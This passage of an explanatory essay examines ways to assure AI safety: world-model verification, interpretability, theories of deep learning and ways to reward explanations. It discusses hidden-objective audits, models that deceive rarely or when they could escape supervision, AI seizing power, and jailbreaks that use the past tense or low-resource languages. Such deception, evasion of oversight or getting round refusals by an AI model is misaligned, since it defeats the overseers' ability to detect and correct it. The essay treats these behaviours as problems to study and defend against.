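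David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to account for the outside world in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Developers would write a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect everything around it, and a *safety specification*, which defines the effects they will accept. A *verifier* would then prove that, if the world model is accurate, the AI stays within the specification or breaks it no more often than a stated limit allows.

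That proviso can dominate the result. Let ε be the limit on the probability of harm in the proof, and let d be the probability that the world model or the specification is wrong in some way that matters. In the worst case, where every such mistake leads to harm, the real limit is

(1 − d) × ε + d

If ε is one in a billion and d is 1%, the real limit is about 1%. A proof with an ε a thousand times smaller would leave it at about 1%.

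Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal proofs are about symbols, and that developers could at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Nobody can describe a human body, let alone a city, in enough detail to prove what will happen to it. Worden adds in *AI and World Models* (2026) that many harmful effects of AI would come from how people react to it. A world model for an AI that sends emails would have to predict what the recipients will think and do.

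One response is to include doubt about the world model in the calculation. Worden discusses a plan by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the risk of actions that another AI proposed but would not act in the world itself. It would base its estimates on many hypotheses, weighted by the evidence. This is better than trusting a single model, but the estimate could still be badly wrong if none of the hypotheses was close to the truth.

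A second response is to restrict the AI until a simple world model is enough. Worden gives the example of a steam locomotive, which hardly ever leaves its rails, so engineers assessing its safety can ignore what it would do on a beach or in a street. Software engineers could similarly try to prove that an agent cannot change any file outside one folder, whatever commands it gives. They would need an accurate model of the computer, but not of human society. Such a proof wouldn't show that the agent was aligned, but the restriction could make its failures survivable.

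Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme based on the Guaranteed Safe AI approach. AI systems have become very good at writing formal proofs, so the verifier may be the easiest part to automate. Anthropic, for example, used AI to produce a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A search could also propose world models, but it would have to score them by how well they fit past observations, and a good fit would be little evidence that a model is accurate under different conditions. Premise 1 therefore applies to the world model, but not to the proof.

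### Looking inside the model

Worden thinks nobody will ever be able to extend test results from a large neural network to new cases. Worden's example is a program that multiplies numbers by looking up each answer in a vast table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 multiplications right, users know only that those 120 answers are right. They can trust a pocket calculator because an engineer can prove that its method works for any two numbers. In Worden's view, a neural network is like the table because the only accurate account of it is a list of billions of connection strengths.

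This goes too far, since interpretability researchers have found methods inside networks that looked like tables. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network had trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers but was also right about the rest. Nanda and colleagues found that it turned each number into angles, as on a clock face, and combined them with rules such as

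cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A rotation by x followed by a rotation by y is a rotation by x + y, for any x and y. This explains why the network succeeds on the other 70% of pairs, and nobody could have learned that explanation from the score.

Understanding a mechanism can also make a proof easier. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for 151 small networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input, which soon becomes impractical. Understanding more of how the networks worked let them write shorter proofs, and a more faithful account of the mechanism let them prove a higher minimum. Their results suggest that understanding may be the way to make proofs about larger networks practical, though small errors in the account of each part added up quickly.

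With large language models, interpretability is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal something that talking to it does not, at least when researchers know there is something to find.

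Showing that nothing is wrong is much harder. Suppose researchers find the part of a network that makes it report its own best guess, and confirm that switching that part off makes the model less honest. They have found one reason for its honesty, but another part might still make it lie when it has a chance to escape supervision, and that part might never have been active while they were watching. An account that explains 99.9% of what a network does can still miss behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations.

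Researchers also have to find out whether a mechanism carries over to other models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that most studies examine a single model, often at a single moment in its training. One study that compared several models and stages of training found the general mechanism was consistent, but the components carrying it out changed. Popular tools for dividing a network's activity into meaningful features can give different features when started from different random numbers.

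AI agents could do much of this work, since they can switch off components one at a time and record the effects. They would also need a score, such as how well a proposed mechanism reproduces the network's answers on some set of inputs. Two different mechanisms can give the same answers on all of those inputs, as the two formulas for falling bodies did at 1, 2 and 3 metres. A search for mechanisms would therefore need varied tests of its own.

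### Theories of training

Interpretability researchers usually examine a finished model, but Biderman and colleagues want them to also ask why it developed as it did. They compare most current safety work to leaving a mistake in a film scene and planning to fix it in post-production. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to some prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model. Extra training to refuse harmful requests can be similarly shallow, and users have got round it by asking in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

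Chen and colleagues' agents did the same kind of repair work, because each search began with a model that already had the fault. Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, adjust training when it is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. They treat these abilities as signs of understanding rather than proof of it, since someone could also find a successful recipe by trying enough of them, "with no account of why it works".

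When a developer is deciding whether to release a particular model, what is inside it may matter more than how it got there. The training history becomes important when the developer wants to use the same method on the next model. Memorisation is a privacy risk when a model learns personal details from its training data. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained versions of a large model predicted what the finished model would memorise better than smaller, fully trained models did. If other safety problems follow that pattern, searches on small models may be a poor substitute for watching the large one as it trains.

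Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that researchers are beginning to assemble a general theory of how neural networks learn. They admit that engineers found most current training methods by trial and error and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. But they are hopeful because nothing about training is hidden. A computer repeats a known rule many times:

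new connection strengths = old strengths − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of each training step. Researchers can record every number involved, which biologists cannot do with a brain. Simon and colleagues think the real obstacle is complexity, and they expect the theory to describe overall quantities, as physicists describe the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

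A few such descriptions already work. *Scaling laws* predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from its size or the computing power used to train it. A typical law has the form

loss = L₀ + c / N^α

where N is the number of parameters and L₀ is a floor that larger models approach. Suppose that models with 10 million, 100 million and one billion parameters have losses 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 above the floor. Each tenfold increase halves the excess, so a model with 10 billion should be 0.1 above it. AI companies use such predictions to plan expensive training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong.

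Engineers can also transfer training settings from small models to large ones, and here they have something like the ratio that let Durand and Lesley scale up a propeller. Each unit in a network adds up signals from n other units. With a common training method, one step changes each of the n connections by an amount proportional to the learning rate. The changes mostly push the sum in the same direction, so it moves by roughly

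n × learning rate

Keeping the product of learning rate and width constant keeps training steps the same size in a wider network. If a learning rate of 0.008 works best with 256 units per layer, a network 32 times as wide needs 0.008 / 32, or 0.00025. Greg Yang and colleagues used this reasoning in 2022 to tune a model with 40 million parameters and apply the settings to one with 6.7 billion.

Neither success gets developers close to a safety guarantee, because the existing theory is mostly about averages. Simon and colleagues say that this research favours accurate predictions of typical behaviour over strict limits on the worst case. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation in a million, and this adds as much as 5 to its loss in those conversations. Its average loss would rise by 0.000005, too little to notice. A theory could therefore predict the average loss almost perfectly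 without revealing the deception. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) also finds that predictions about neural networks usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity describes both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit.

### Where theories stop working

People can rely on even a good theory beyond its limits, as engineers did with the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. By the 1930s, engineers had worked out that the weight of a long suspension bridge helps to keep it stiff, so they could use shallower girders under the road. The theory was right about steady loads. At Tacoma, the designer, Leon Moisseiff, relied on it to use girders only 8 feet deep on a span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to 350, compared with 1 to 168 for the Golden Gate Bridge.

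By the theory, the bridge could stand the steady push of a wind of about 120 miles an hour. In November 1940, four months after it opened, it twisted itself apart in a wind of about 42. The push of the wind rises with the square of its speed, so the steady force that day was only

(42 / 120)² ≈ 0.12

or about an eighth of what the bridge could bear. The theory did not include the way that wind and a twisting deck can reinforce each other. Heavier, deeper bridges had been too stiff for this to matter, so their long success gave no warning.

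Opponents of premise 3 can fairly object that Moisseiff understood suspension bridges and was still wrong. But anyone who understood the theory could have pointed out that it covered only steady loads and asked what else wind might do to a light, flexible deck. Someone who had only a list of successful bridges would not have known to ask this. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels because they know which effect to look for. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to be explicit about its limits, as physics textbooks are. If an AI could do irreversible harm, its developers would have to discover the effect missing from their theory before it caused that harm.

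Automated search could help build such a theory. Researchers found the scaling laws largely by training many models of different sizes and fitting curves to the results, well before they could explain the pattern well. Agents could look for similar regularities in models' honesty, which someone could then try to explain.

### Rewarding explanations

A search produces whatever its selection rule favours. Developers who want explanations from it would do better to reward correct predictions about experiments that nobody has run yet than to select for explanations that are easy to understand, since these can still be false.

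After an agent submits a method, researchers could choose ten changes to it or to the test conditions, and ask the agent how likely each one is to make the method fail. They would need a scoring rule that rewards honesty about uncertainty. One such rule gives each prediction

1 − (p − x)²

where p is the stated probability of failure, and x is 1 if the method fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the agent thinks failure is 70% likely. Reporting 0.7 earns it an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51, or 0.79. Claiming to be certain of failure earns only 0.7, so the agent does best by reporting what it believes.

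The choice of experiments matters too, because an agent could score well on trivial changes just by predicting that nothing will happen. A prediction is most informative when rival explanations predict a different result. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue of similar length. Naturalists found the moth about four decades later. For the winning method against deception, a similarly risky prediction would be that removing the true passages from the training data makes the model contradict true statements as well as false ones.

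An agent might still predict well without being able to explain how, just as the tide table gives predictions without an explanation. To test for this, researchers could give the agent's written explanation to a person or another AI model that had not seen the experiments. If these readers get eight of ten new predictions right with the explanation and five without it, the explanation contains some information about why the method works. A persuasive but false explanation would not help them, and could make their predictions worse.

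This would add computing time to a search. Ten half-hour experiments on each of the 20 best methods would take 100 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 75 hours for 150 ordinary runs like those in the deception search. Developers could manage that, but they would also have to accept that a method they can explain may be a better choice than one with a slightly higher score.

With such a rule, the search would no longer be purely empirical, because a method would need an explanation to win. But developers could still test the explanations only in ways that are safe, so no agent could earn a point for correctly predicting what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

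### Verified and understood findings

Until agents can reliably explain their results, developers will have many methods that appear to work for unknown reasons. Heidari and Mohseni suggest keeping track of which findings are only verified and which are also understood. They call a finding *verified* if somebody has checked it by a method that the scientific community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. They call it *understood* only if people in that community can also explain, defend and challenge it.

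A verified finding may be narrower than it sounds. Chen and colleagues verified that their best method against deception raised scores on several benchmarks, but not that it makes models honest in general, so calling the method "verified" would be misleading. The label should apply to a specific claim, stated with the conditions under which someone checked it.

Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for handling AI-found results that no one can explain. Researchers should state in their papers whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and they should disclose when an argument depends on an unexplained one. Funders should pay for explaining such results, and researchers should start with those whose failure would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse, or on which many other results depend. The rule about dependence would be especially useful in a safety assessment, because it would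 show when several reassuring studies rely on the same unexplained finding.

The rules allow people to use some things they cannot explain. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors prescribe a treatment that has passed its trials, such as lithium, while researchers work out why it helps. For a training method meant to keep a very capable AI from seizing control, developers would need the explanation before they used the method, because they may have no chance to reverse a failure.
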